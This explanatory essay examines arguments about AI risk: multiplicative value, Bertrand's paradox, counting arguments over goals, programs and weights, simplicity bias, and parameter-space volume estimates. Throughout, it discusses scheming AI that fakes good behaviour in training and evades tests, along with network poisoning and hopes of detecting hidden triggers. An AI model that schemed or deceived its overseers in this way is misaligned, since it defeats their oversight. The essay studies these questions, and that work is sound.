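*No Easy Eutopia*, from the research organisation Forethought's *Better Futures* series, argues that on many moral views the value of the future is more like a product of several factors. A world of happy and free people who are all copies of one another might fall far short of the best, and so might a very diverse world of happy drones. The paper illustrates this by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03, and fewer than one future in a thousand has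 a value above 0.5.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10<sup>−20</sup> of the best future's value. Extending the five-factor model to 66 factors would be enough for that. If each of the five factors were instead between 0.9 and 1, the product would average 0.77. Shared causes also matter, because a society wise enough to get one factor right may be wise enough to get the others right. If all five factors always had the same value, the product would exceed 0.5 in about 13 per cent of futures.

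The threshold in this argument is also much higher than the one in arguments about catastrophe. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and says there is nothing special about that cutoff. A future could miss it and still be wonderful for everyone in it. So almost all futures could fall short of "mostly great" even if almost none are catastrophic.

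#### What a strong optimizer does with an error

Errors that are small and harmless in ordinary situations may become large in the situations a powerful AI seeks out. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out as a utility function, and fragile mainly while they are being defined. The robustness claim has a simple mathematical basis. If two utility functions differ by at most 1 unit on every possible world, then the world that scores highest on one is within 2 units of the highest score on the other, so optimizing hard for the first does little harm by the standard of the second.

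However, training can check a learned goal only in the situations it covers. The goal could match ours closely in all of those and still be badly wrong about a strange world that nobody thought of, and an optimizer will prefer that world if the learned goal rates it highly enough. Grace's comparison with faces doesn't settle this, because an image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the most face-like image. When researchers have searched for the image that most strongly activates some part of an image-recognition network, without restricting the search to natural-looking pictures, they have often got patterns that look like noise. Her evidence is therefore reassuring about AI systems that behave roughly as their training examples did, but less informative about systems that search for whatever a learned goal rates highest.

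Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts for the sake of argument that human values are fragile when an AI optimizes the long-term future extremely hard. But he thinks developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error. Such a system only needs to turn down the opportunities to go rogue that it actually meets, and it can do that without wanting the same future as we do. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though an adversary can fool them with pictures that wouldn't fool a person. In the model, the same training process with the same error rate could be hopeless for one kind of AI and adequate for another, because the tolerance is different.

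Carlsmith's argument is stronger for systems of intermediate ability than for superintelligent ones. A system with even some long-term goals may look for a harmful plan that its scruples happen to allow, and the stranger its motives, the harder it is to predict which plans they will allow. His proposal also gives no extra protection against a system that fakes good behaviour in training. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs refusing power when they are smarter than people and have alien motives, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work. They agree with him that AI which accepts human control is a better near-term aim than AI with perfect values, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too.

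## How the choice of coordinates and weighting changes "most"

In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a problem about a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, the triangle's corners touching the circle. Someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. Bertrand asked how likely it is to be longer than a side of the triangle, and found three answers:

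| What we draw evenly | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its two endpoints, around the circle | With a corner of the triangle at one endpoint, the other lands on the arc between the other two corners | 1/3 |
| Its distance from the centre | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Its midpoint, over the disc | The midpoint lands in a central disc with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

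All three methods follow the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. But *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) converts each description into the other two and shows that a distribution that is even in one is uneven in the others. For example, half of the possible distances from the centre are less than half the radius, but the midpoints at those distances fill only a quarter of the disc.

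In a 2026 essay on counting arguments, Ratnam applies the paradox to AI. A person who says that most goals are dangerous spreads probability evenly over goals, as Bertrand spread it over midpoints. Goals are only one way to summarize an AI system, and an even spread over them is uneven over weight settings or behaviours. Ratnam compares this to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa, though Africa is about 14 times as big.

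The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by extending it to everything Bertrand had left unstated. The problem doesn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if we shrink or move the circle, and Jaynes argued that only 1/2 passes this test. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) objects that the result still depends on how one selects the chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) reads the principle as requiring only that the answer stay the same when the circle is rotated, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is then allowed. For example, if every chord is 0.4 of a radius from the centre, in a random direction, all of them are longer than the triangle's side. At 0.6 of a radius none are, and mixing the two in different proportions gives every answer in between.

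The size of a set of chords still isn't arbitrary. According to *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), indifference alone can't determine how to measure that size, but specifying the physical process that makes the chord random can. If we scatter long straws over a circle painted on a floor, about half of the straws that cross the circle make long chords, which we can check by counting. For AI systems, the corresponding physical process is training.

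### More dimensions, more disagreement

Bertrand's answers differ by a factor of two at most. With many dimensions, two reasonable-looking choices can give "almost all" and "almost none".

When new coordinates y replace old coordinates x, the density changes by the rule

p<sub>Y</sub>(y) = p<sub>X</sub>(x) / |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of rates at which each new coordinate changes with each old one. The absolute value of its determinant, |det J(x)|, is the factor by which the change of coordinates multiplies volume near x. Stretching every axis by 1 per cent makes this factor 1.01<sup>d</sup> in d dimensions, which is about 2.7 in a hundred dimensions, 21,000 in a thousand, and 10<sup>4321</sup> in a million.

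If a change of coordinates stretches space equally everywhere, every region grows by the same factor and keeps its share of the volume. Uneven stretching can change those shares greatly in high dimensions. For example, if a region has 0.1 per cent of the volume in a thousand dimensions, and the new coordinates stretch it by 1 per cent along every axis and leave the rest alone, its share rises to about 95 per cent.

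Suppose an AI's goal consists of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, each measuring how much the AI cares about one thing that people value, and the goal is safe if their average is at least 0.4. One person spreads probability evenly over each number, and another spreads it evenly over each number's square root, a difference like the one between Bertrand's distances and midpoints. They disagree only moderately about a single number, which has a 60 per cent chance of being at least 0.4 for the first person and a 37 per cent chance for the second. But the average of all 1,000 numbers is very likely to be close to 0.5 for the first person and 0.33 for the second. The first therefore concludes that fewer than one goal in 10<sup>26</sup> is unsafe, and the second that fewer than one in a billion is safe.

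Weight settings have the same problem. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that rewriting a network in new coordinates can change both the mode and how "flat" a solution looks, meaning how little the error rises when the weights shift slightly. These inconsistencies disappear if researchers state the metric (the rule for measuring distances between settings) and convert it to the new coordinates along with everything else, but they usually leave it implicit. Even when they state it, the question of which metric to start with remains open.

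Statisticians have a standard way to choose a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates, called the Jeffreys prior. It weights a region by how many distinguishable predictions its settings make. Abbott and Machta's *Far from Asymptopia* (2022) shows that this prior introduces enormous bias in typical scientific models with many parameters. Only a few combinations of parameters matter much in such models, but the Jeffreys prior treats all the parameters equally. If 1,000 nearly irrelevant directions are each 1 per cent wider at one end of the relevant range than at the other, the wider end gets 21,000 times as much weight. Abbott and Machta propose a different prior, which depends on how much data the scientist will collect. It approaches the Jeffreys prior only when the amount of data is exponential in the number of parameters.

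The right measure depends on what we use it for. The width of irrelevant directions is a nuisance to a scientist estimating a physical constant. But it matters if we want to know what a network with randomly drawn weights computes, because a behaviour that leaves more directions free comes up more often.

### A count that predicts the wrong thing

Belrose and Pope's main objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is a parody with the same form as the argument for schemers:

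1. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function.
2. A network that overfits, meaning that it fits its training data and fails on everything else, can do almost anything on new inputs.
3. So there are "more" networks that overfit.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

They work through an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. There are therefore 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>, functions that assign one of those sums to each problem, correctly or not. The training data contained 992 problems, and about 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of the functions fit that data perfectly.

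Belrose and Pope report that, among the functions that fit the training data, the share with more than 50 per cent accuracy on new problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits, nobody would ever see a network learn to add, but networks do. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

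Networks can represent the bad functions, but training doesn't normally find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but failed on other data.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is at fault. It seems to work for coins and dice, but people make dice so that each side comes up equally often. A die in the air can have any orientation, and if we were indifferent about its final orientation, we'd expect it to often come to rest on a corner or an edge. We can also use indifference to give any event a probability of 50 per cent by grouping outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

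They apply the same criticism to Carlsmith's hazy argument. Their parody is that there are many ways to overfit, so without some account of why training avoids them, overfitting deserves substantial weight. This parody is less damaging, because it was sensible to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had trained large networks, and experiments later provided the missing evidence. The hazy argument implies that we need the same kind of evidence about scheming, which is harder to get because a schemer tries to pass the tests.

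#### Huemer's restriction

The philosopher Michael Huemer says that the dominant response to these paradoxes is probably to declare the principle of indifference false. He proposes restricting it instead, so that when one quantity explains another, we apply indifference to the explaining quantity and derive the other's probabilities from it. In a standard example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Indifference about side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is under half a metre, while indifference about volume gives 1/8. If side length explains volume, Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

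This rule could support the argument for schemers without also supporting the parody. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, we could be indifferent about goals but not about behaviours.

Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's rule and the goal slot. They think ascribing a goal is just classifying a pattern of behaviour, so behaviour is more fundamental. They also think training is unlikely to build a slot, because machinery that can serve any goal must carry information that is useless for the current one. They add that even an explicit internal objective might not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They expect that a planner with more plans to choose from would find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the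 operating room constantly and never operating, but would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers. One critic replied that people seem to have internal goals and sometimes scheme, whatever goals turn out to be.

Even if a network did have a goal slot, Huemer's rule wouldn't have us apply indifference to its contents. The weights explain the contents, and the starting weights, the data and the training procedure explain the weights. At that level we hardly need indifference, because developers choose the distribution of the starting weights and a computer draws from it. Belrose said in the discussion that an argument using this actual distribution would be the correct version, though she wouldn't call it a counting argument.

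### Counting implementations

Hubinger agrees that the parody's conclusion is false, but he thinks its mistake lies in what it counts. His example is a set of data points that lie on a straight line. Someone argues that a learning system will probably memorize the points, because there is only one way to implement the line and there are countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger rejects the claim that there is only one way to implement the line. The line is a single function, but a huge number of programs compute it, because we can add comments or other useless bits to the shortest program.

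To see how much difference this makes, suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, and that instructions for the line take up 100 of those bits while a table of the data takes up 600.

1. A program that implements the line has 900 bits left over. If it ignores them, they can be anything, which gives 2<sup>900</sup> programs.
2. A program that starts with the table has 400 bits left over, and these determine what it does on new inputs. That gives 2<sup>400</sup> programs, counting every possible way of behaving elsewhere.
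3. So a program drawn evenly from the two groups is 2<sup>500</sup> times as likely to implement the line, even though the line is a single function and the memorizing programs can compute a vast number of them.

The prediction for the addition experiment is also correct. In a table of 992 sums, the answers alone take about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition might need a few hundred.

The same figures apply to a second parody by Belrose and Pope, in which overfitting should be simpler than generalizing because an overfitting network can output a constant on every new input. The parody fails because the network's behavior also includes the 992 exceptions to that constant, which are not simple.

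Weight settings can behave like these programs. In the small network with three weights, most random settings give the same output for every input, although few of the possible truth tables do. Researchers have also measured a bias towards simple functions in larger networks.

So the parody's failure is not an objection to counting programs or weight settings. Hubinger said his arguments for deceptive alignment had always counted these. Belrose replied that most readers would naturally take the argument to be about functions, and that if Hubinger meant weight settings, "more of them scheme" was an empirical claim that could easily be false.

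#### Turner's rejoinder

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about power-seeking, agreed that functions are the wrong things to count, but he doubted that anyone had done the right count. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger had said that there is essentially only one model whose goals exactly match its developers', and more than one of the rival kinds. Turner pointed out that this can't be true of weight settings. For example, reordering the 1,000 units in one layer of a network, along with their connections, gives about 4 × 10<sup>2567</sup> settings that all compute the same function.

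Hubinger replied that he had been simplifying for a talk. He said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space, but that people don't understand it well enough to do so effectively. He therefore uses the most realistic substitute he can reason about, such as a distribution over programs or circuits. Turner took this as conceding the point. He wrote that reviving the argument would require estimating what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Belrose added that gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a circuit of fixed size and structure, so results about programs of varying length may not carry over.

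The reorderings don't favour either side, since schemers have practically as many of them as other models do. The relative number of schemers depends on how much of the network each kind of model leaves free. A non-schemer has to specify the intended goal, and a schemer has to contain the machinery for deceiving people. If the goal takes 50 bits and the machinery takes 30, schemers outnumber non-schemers by about a million to one (2<sup>20</sup>), and swapping the two figures reverses the ratio. Nobody can estimate either figure for a large network nearly that precisely.

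Turner concluded that the published counting arguments give practically no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning produces schemers. That seems right, because nobody has carried out the count. The lack of a count isn't evidence that schemers are rare either, and Turner said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy. He still worries about people who deliberately turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects.

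### Weighting goals by their length

Another way to choose a measure is to write every goal in some fixed language and give shorter descriptions more weight, halving the probability for each extra bit. To keep the total from exceeding 1, no description may be the beginning of another. Here is a tiny language of this kind:

| Goal | Description | Length in bits | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
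| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Each of 2<sup>100</sup> others | 111, then 100 more bits | 103 | 1/2<sup>103</sup> |

Practically all of the goals are in the last row if each goal counts equally. Weighting goals by length instead gives that whole row a total probability of 1/8 and gives goal A a probability of 1/2.

This distribution has no typical set in Shannon's sense. The average surprise is 14.25 bits, but no goal's surprise is near that, since each is either at most 3 bits or exactly 103. The most probable goal, A, is also the best single guess, as the mode was for the machine that usually prints 1,000 heads. The results about thin shells don't apply because they need many independent parts, and here a few short descriptions hold most of the probability. The 2<sup>100</sup> goals with 103 bits of surprise together hold only 1/8 of it. If A is a benign goal, at least half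 of the draws are benign, and if A is "make as many paperclips as possible", at least half are not.

So the weighting depends heavily on which goals have short descriptions, and that depends on the language. A standard theorem limits the effect of changing languages. If a program of c bits can translate one general-purpose language into another, the translation adds at most c bits to any description, so a goal's weight falls by a factor of at most 2<sup>c</sup>. But even a 100-bit translator allows a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. Belrose and Pope also object that if we choose a language because it gives likely goals short descriptions, then calling a goal "simple" only means that it is likely.

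Hubinger and Belrose disagreed about whether this weighting is a form of indifference. Hubinger said it is, because it starts by making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, while Belrose disagreed because the result is an exponentially strong preference for short programs. Both descriptions are accurate. As in Bertrand's problem, a distribution that is even over one set of things (here, bits) can be very uneven over another (programs).

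#### Leaving the goal to chance

Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, used length to restate the pessimistic argument. If we count goals, the list that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" has far more entries than the single goal "helpfulness". Weighting by length gives a similar answer, because "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". A system that contained only the shorter phrase might take its goal from whatever bits happened to come next.

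In the table, the opening 111 works like the phrase "the goal is". Each strange goal has little probability, but together they have as much as the three-bit opening itself. If the intended goal took 20 bits more than the opening, the strange goals together would be about a million times as probable as it. Making one very simple goal the most likely wouldn't necessarily help. Byrnes thinks the simplest possible goal, which might be something like "blackness", would obviously be bad for us.

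This is a better argument than a count of functions, since it doesn't imply that networks can't learn to add. But it works only if the system has a slot that random bits can fill, and if nearly any filling produces good behaviour in training. The second condition requires a system that already understands its situation and schemes competently. Byrnes says he is assuming powerful AI, for which that condition is more plausible, and he doubts that this describes current language models well. He also allows that scheming takes more computation than honesty, so a weighting that penalizes computing time would count against scheming, though perhaps only slightly.

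### Friendly goals under almost any measure

The reply that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure also came up in the discussion of Ratnam's essay, where a critic argued that friendly goals will fill only a tiny part of almost any space we choose unless we build in a lot of specific information to favour them. Ratnam replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments.

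The reply is correct, which becomes clear when we make "almost any" precise. Take a list of N goals, of which k are friendly. To say what most probability distributions over the list are like, we need a measure on those distributions. If the measure treats all the goals alike, so that swapping any two makes no difference, then the average probability of drawing a friendly goal is exactly k/N, the same as if we had counted the goals equally. If it doesn't treat them alike, someone has to justify the way it favours some of them.

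In the addition example, if we choose a distribution over the 10<sup>430,100,828</sup> functions in a way that treats them all alike, it will almost certainly give correct addition a negligible probability. Training on 992 sums still produces networks that add, because the learning system is biased towards simple functions, and this bias and the examples together make some functions much more likely than others.

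But the critic's claim includes an exception for specific information, which makes it hard to deny. A process with no connection to human values is very unlikely to produce them by accident. The claim doesn't settle whether the information about human values in the training data affects the system's goals or only its knowledge of what people want. The critic agreed that almost all the effort goes into figuring out how training changes the starting odds.

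Ratnam would rather not put a single number on those starting odds, because we know so little about the process. The critic thought it was impossible in practice to avoid choosing a number, and proposed an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take the bet must have some probability in mind. But a person who cares only about expected winnings should take it if the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion, so accepting is compatible with almost any view of the risk.

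## What randomly drawn weights compute, and how their volume is measured

If we draw a network's weights from the distribution developers use for its starting weights, the probability of a behaviour is the share of random weight settings that produce it. For a small network, we can estimate these probabilities by drawing weights many times and counting how often each behaviour occurs.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew a small network's weights at random up to ten billion times. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 internal units, and one output of 0 or 1. Its behaviour is a truth table with 128 rows, so there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible tables, and the network can produce almost all of them. Some tables came up repeatedly,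 whereas ten billion draws would almost certainly have given ten billion different tables if all were equally probable. The common tables were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten them a lot.

The r-th most common table had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), so the most common one came up in about 1.1 per cent of draws. If this rule holds for every table, the rarest is nearly 39 orders of magnitude less probable than the most common. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in ten billion. The results were similar whether the weights came from a bell curve or a uniform distribution.

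### Why complex behaviours are rare

A general argument from information theory explains why the common behaviours are simple:

1. List all the behaviours from most to least probable.
2. The probabilities add up to 1, so a behaviour with probability p must be among the first 1/p on the list.
3. Its place on the list is therefore a number no larger than 1/p, which takes about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits to write down.
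4. A short program that contains the network's design can rebuild the list and look up that place. So the behaviour has a description of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, plus the length of the program.

A behaviour that randomly drawn weights produce often must therefore have a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of the form P(f) ≤ 2<sup>−aK(f)+b</sup>, where P(f) is the probability of drawing weights that produce the behaviour f, K(f) is the approximate length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Because this is only an upper limit, simple behaviours can be rare too. The argument also doesn't prove that any given network is biased, which is why the experiments matter.

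Most random draws need not be simple, even if each simple behaviour is more probable than each complex one, because there are far more complex behaviours. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of behaviours. If it also halves the probability of each, the total probability is the same at every description length. Under the fitted rule, the surprise of a random draw is spread almost evenly between about 6 and 134 bits, so the distribution has no typical set in Shannon's sense. By contrast, a table filled in by coin tosses has only about a one-in-a-million chance of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than the maximum.

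Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how much this cancellation matters. Their network again took seven inputs, but it had ten layers of 40 units, each with an S-shaped response called tanh. In such a network, increasing the spread of the random weights weakens the bias towards simple tables, so they could vary the bias without changing the design. They drew 100 million weight settings at each of several spreads from 1 to 8.

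At a spread of 1, the draws were almost evenly distributed over the levels of complexity. At a spread of 8, the simplest tables were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times as probable as the average table, but there are so few of them that most draws were complex. Even a slightly weaker bias toward simple tables has a large effect. If each extra bit lowered a table's probability by a factor of 2<sup>0.9</sup> instead of 2, the tables needing 128 bits would together be about 7,000 times as probable as the simplest ones.

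Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> tables fit any 64 rows, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the other rows. When the correct table was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made far more errors than those with the stronger bias. Both did badly when the table was very complex. In larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy on new images likewise fell as the spread of the starting weights increased.

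### The bias depends on the design

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias by drawing random weights for many kinds of network. Each network took the two coordinates of a point and output one number, so they could show its whole behaviour as a greyscale picture. They measured complexity in three ways, including how well the picture compressed and how rapidly it varied across space.

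With ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, virtually all the pictures were smooth, and making the network deeper or the weights larger hardly changed this. Complex pictures were possible but needed precisely adjusted weights. With tanh or sine units, the pictures became far more intricate as the depth or the weights increased. One network, built to have no preference between slow and rapid variation, produced what looked like white noise. This network could be trained in the usual way but was practically useless. So the volume argument depends on components that engineers have kept partly because they work, not on a property of all neural networks.

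A bias towards simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong rule. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, where either the digit or the colour was enough to predict the answer. The networks most biased towards simplicity relied on the colour, and those with an intermediate bias were better at using the digit. On a task with a rapidly repeating arithmetic pattern, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new cases, while some networks biased towards greater complexity succeeded. If a simpler goal earns the same reward as the one intended for an AI, a bias towards simplicity makes the AI less likely to learn the intended goal.

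### An untrained network is inert

Teney and colleagues also tested an untrained GPT-2, an early language model. For each of 1,000 random weight settings, they started with one random token and generated 100 more, always choosing the most probable next token. The resulting sequences were fairly repetitive. Sampling tokens from the model's probabilities would have produced something close to noise, because an untrained model assigns all tokens about the same probability.

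Such a network is neither dangerous nor benign in the sense that matters here. Scheming and helpfulness both need a large number of specific, coordinated responses, which random weights practically never provide. "Most weight settings are harmless" is therefore true under the usual starting distribution, but it is no comfort about trained systems, since most weight settings are useless as well. The arguments about AI risk concern the tiny part of parameter space where networks do well in training. Whether training finds behaviours there in proportion to their volume is a separate question, which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) took up in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

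### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Counting draws works only for behaviours common enough to turn up. For larger networks, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure how much room there is around it. They adapted a method from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. It has four steps:

1. Choose a limit on how much the network's behaviour may change. Scherlis and Belrose measure change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to each possible output, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. With a difference that small, it takes about 100 outputs to get even modest evidence of which network produced them.
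2. Starting at the trained weights, pick a random direction and find the distance r at which the change reaches the limit.
3. Repeat this for many random directions.
4. Average r<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of weights, and multiply the result by the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The power n appears because the volume of a narrow cone of length r is proportional to r<sup>n</sup>. To get a probability instead of a volume, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point along the line by the density of the starting distribution.

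This method measures a star-shaped region, meaning it contains the whole straight line from its centre to each of its points. The region leaves out weight settings that behave the same way but lie beyond a stretch of worse ones. For example, it generally leaves out the copies of the network made by reordering its internal units.

### Typical directions miss most of the volume

The average in the last step is correct in principle but almost impossible to estimate from random directions. Consider an ellipse that extends 1 unit from its centre along the short axis and 10 units along the long axis. The squared distance to the edge is 1.98 in the direction halfway between the axes, but its average over all directions is 10. About a fifth of the directions, those closest to the long axis, contain about four fifths of the area. A few dozen random directions would still give roughly the right area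 for this ellipse.

Now take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. The squared distance r² to its surface in a given direction satisfies

1/r² = u<sub>1</sub>²/R<sub>1</sub>² + … + u<sub>n</sub>²/R<sub>n</sub>²

where R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>n</sub> are the axis lengths, measured from the centre, and u<sub>1</sub>, …, u<sub>n</sub> are the coordinates of the direction, whose squares add up to 1. In a random direction, about half of that total falls on the short axes, give or take 2 percentage points. So 1/r² is close to the plain average of the values 1/R², which makes r² close to the harmonic mean of the squared axis lengths. Here that is 1.98 again, so nearly every random direction gives a distance of about 1.41.

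The ellipsoid's volume depends on the product of its axis lengths, so a ball with the same volume has a radius equal to their geometric mean, which is √10, or 3.16. An estimate based on a distance of 1.41 is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>352</sup>. Most of the ellipsoid's volume lies about 7 units from the centre, in directions with about 99 per cent of their squared length on the long axes. Fewer than one random direction in 10<sup>350</sup> is so concentrated on them, so taking more samples doesn't help.

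The harmonic mean is never larger than the geometric mean, so typical samples underestimate the volume. The method is right on average, so the probability that it gives more than k times the true volume is at most 1/k. Large overestimates are therefore very unlikely, and in practice the method gives a lower bound.

#### Preconditioning

We can fix this by changing the coordinates so that the region becomes rounder. In the example, we divide the 500 long axes by √10 and multiply the 500 short ones by √10, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √10. The volume stays the same because the contractions and expansions cancel. Every direction then gives the exact volume. Scherlis and Belrose call this preconditioning. It amounts to sampling the flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling.

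In a real network, researchers have to find out which directions are flat. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which tends to be large for weights that strongly affect the error. Scherlis and Belrose used these averages for preconditioning. Because large overestimates are so unlikely, they could compare preconditioning methods by checking which gave the largest volume. On a network with 4,810 weights, the Adam averages did much better than no preconditioning. To their surprise, a full table of how the network's behaviour curves in every direction helped very little. They say it's still unclear how close even the improved estimates are to the true volume.

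### One in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>

Scherlis and Belrose applied the method to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that a random draw from its starting distribution would land in the region around the trained model, within 0.01 nats of it, with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>3.6 × 10<sup>8</sup></sup>. The denominator is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros.

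Dividing 360 million orders of magnitude by 31 million weights gives 11.6 orders of magnitude per weight, or about 39 bits. Each weight can't need that much precision, because the standard format for storing a weight has only 32 bits. The figure could instead be so extreme because the method underestimates the volume, or because the trained weights lie far outside the thin shell where random draws fall.

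We can see how these trade off by treating the region as a small ball. Let ρ be the typical change in each weight that the ball allows, and z the typical size of the trained weights, both measured in units of the starting spread. The probability of landing in the ball is then approximately

(ρ × e<sup>−(z² − 1)/2</sup>)<sup>n</sup>

A network inside the shell has z = 1, so only ρ matters. As z grows, the density of the starting distribution falls and the probability falls with it. Several combinations give 11.6 orders of magnitude per weight:

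| Typical size of trained weights (z) | Typical change allowed in each weight (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| 5 | 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 7 | 0.07 |

The first two rows aren't believable descriptions of the true region. Rounding a weight to 32 bits can change it by several parts in 100 million, which would ruin a network that needed the precision those rows imply. The precision in the last row is believable, but that row requires the weights to have grown sevenfold.

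A small increase in the weights takes a network out of the shell. With 31 million weights, the shell has a radius of about 5,568 and a thickness of about 0.7. If training enlarged every weight by 1 per cent, the network would be about 56 units outside the shell, where the density is lower by a factor of about 10<sup>135,000</sup>. That is only 0.004 orders of magnitude per weight, so distance can explain the figure only if the weights grew a lot. Scherlis and Belrose don't report how much the weights grew or how much each cause contributes.

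There is strong reason to think underestimation accounts for much of it. The comparison of behaviour used 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens in total, but Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Over three quarters of the vocabulary therefore never appears in the passages, and the input weights for those tokens, roughly a third of all the model's weights, can take any value without affecting the comparison. These weights should not lower the true probability at all. If the figure were accurate, each of the remaining weights would have to lower the probability by over 17 orders of magnitude.

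Even with this corrected, drawing weights at random wouldn't be a practical way to get a language model. Suppose that a third of the weights don't lower the probability at all, the trained weights lie in the shell, and each of the other 20 million or so can change by a tenth of the starting spread. The probability is still only about 1 in 10<sup>20,000,000</sup>. Choosing a higher limit wouldn't make it practical either. In the measurements, raising the limit 100-fold made every distance about 10 times longer, which lowers the exponent of 360 million by only 31 million.

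The figure covers one model's behaviour, and many other language models would be just as good. Reordering the units in a layer adds only a few thousand orders of magnitude per layer. Nobody knows how many really different models of equal quality there are, so we can't infer the probability of drawing a competent language model from the figure.

### Networks trained to fail

A single volume is little help in predicting which networks training will find, so researchers compare volumes. For the comparison, they deliberately make networks that fit the training data but do badly on new data. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) made such networks by adding misleading examples to the training data, and attributed their rarity in ordinary training to the small volume around them.

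Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify the training data correctly and a second set of examples from the same source incorrectly, which they call poisoning. In their first experiment, a network had to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. They started a poisoned run from every tenth pass through the data in an ordinary training run. Each poisoned run ended at a bad network close to where it started. The bad networks were almost perfect on the training data but classified less than 53 per cent of new points correctly, where guessing would get 50. Ordinary training passed close to all of these networks and reached 98.5 per cent on new points.

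Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers, giving both networks the same design and starting weights. Both classified every training image correctly, but on new images the normal network was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the poisoned one 28.2 per cent. They then used 3,000 random directions to measure the regions where the training error stays low, and found that the normal networks' regions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the poisoned networks' regions.

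A small difference in width is enough to produce that enormous ratio. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size they give for a network of the same type on another set of images, a region just 9 per cent wider in every direction has 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume. The result also fits what we know about high dimensions. The poisoned objective steered the network into a small region, and in high dimensions such a region can lie close to almost every point and still be nearly impossible to hit by chance.

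Scherlis and Belrose repeated the test on a network with 3.4 million weights that classifies small photographs. The poisoned version again had the smaller volume, with and without preconditioning. This was true even when they measured volume using only ordinary training images, which both versions classified well, so the measurement detected a difference that performance on those images didn't reveal. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect scheming or hidden triggers. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of its training, so a single measurement during that period would have given the opposite result. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around when its performance on new images began to diverge.

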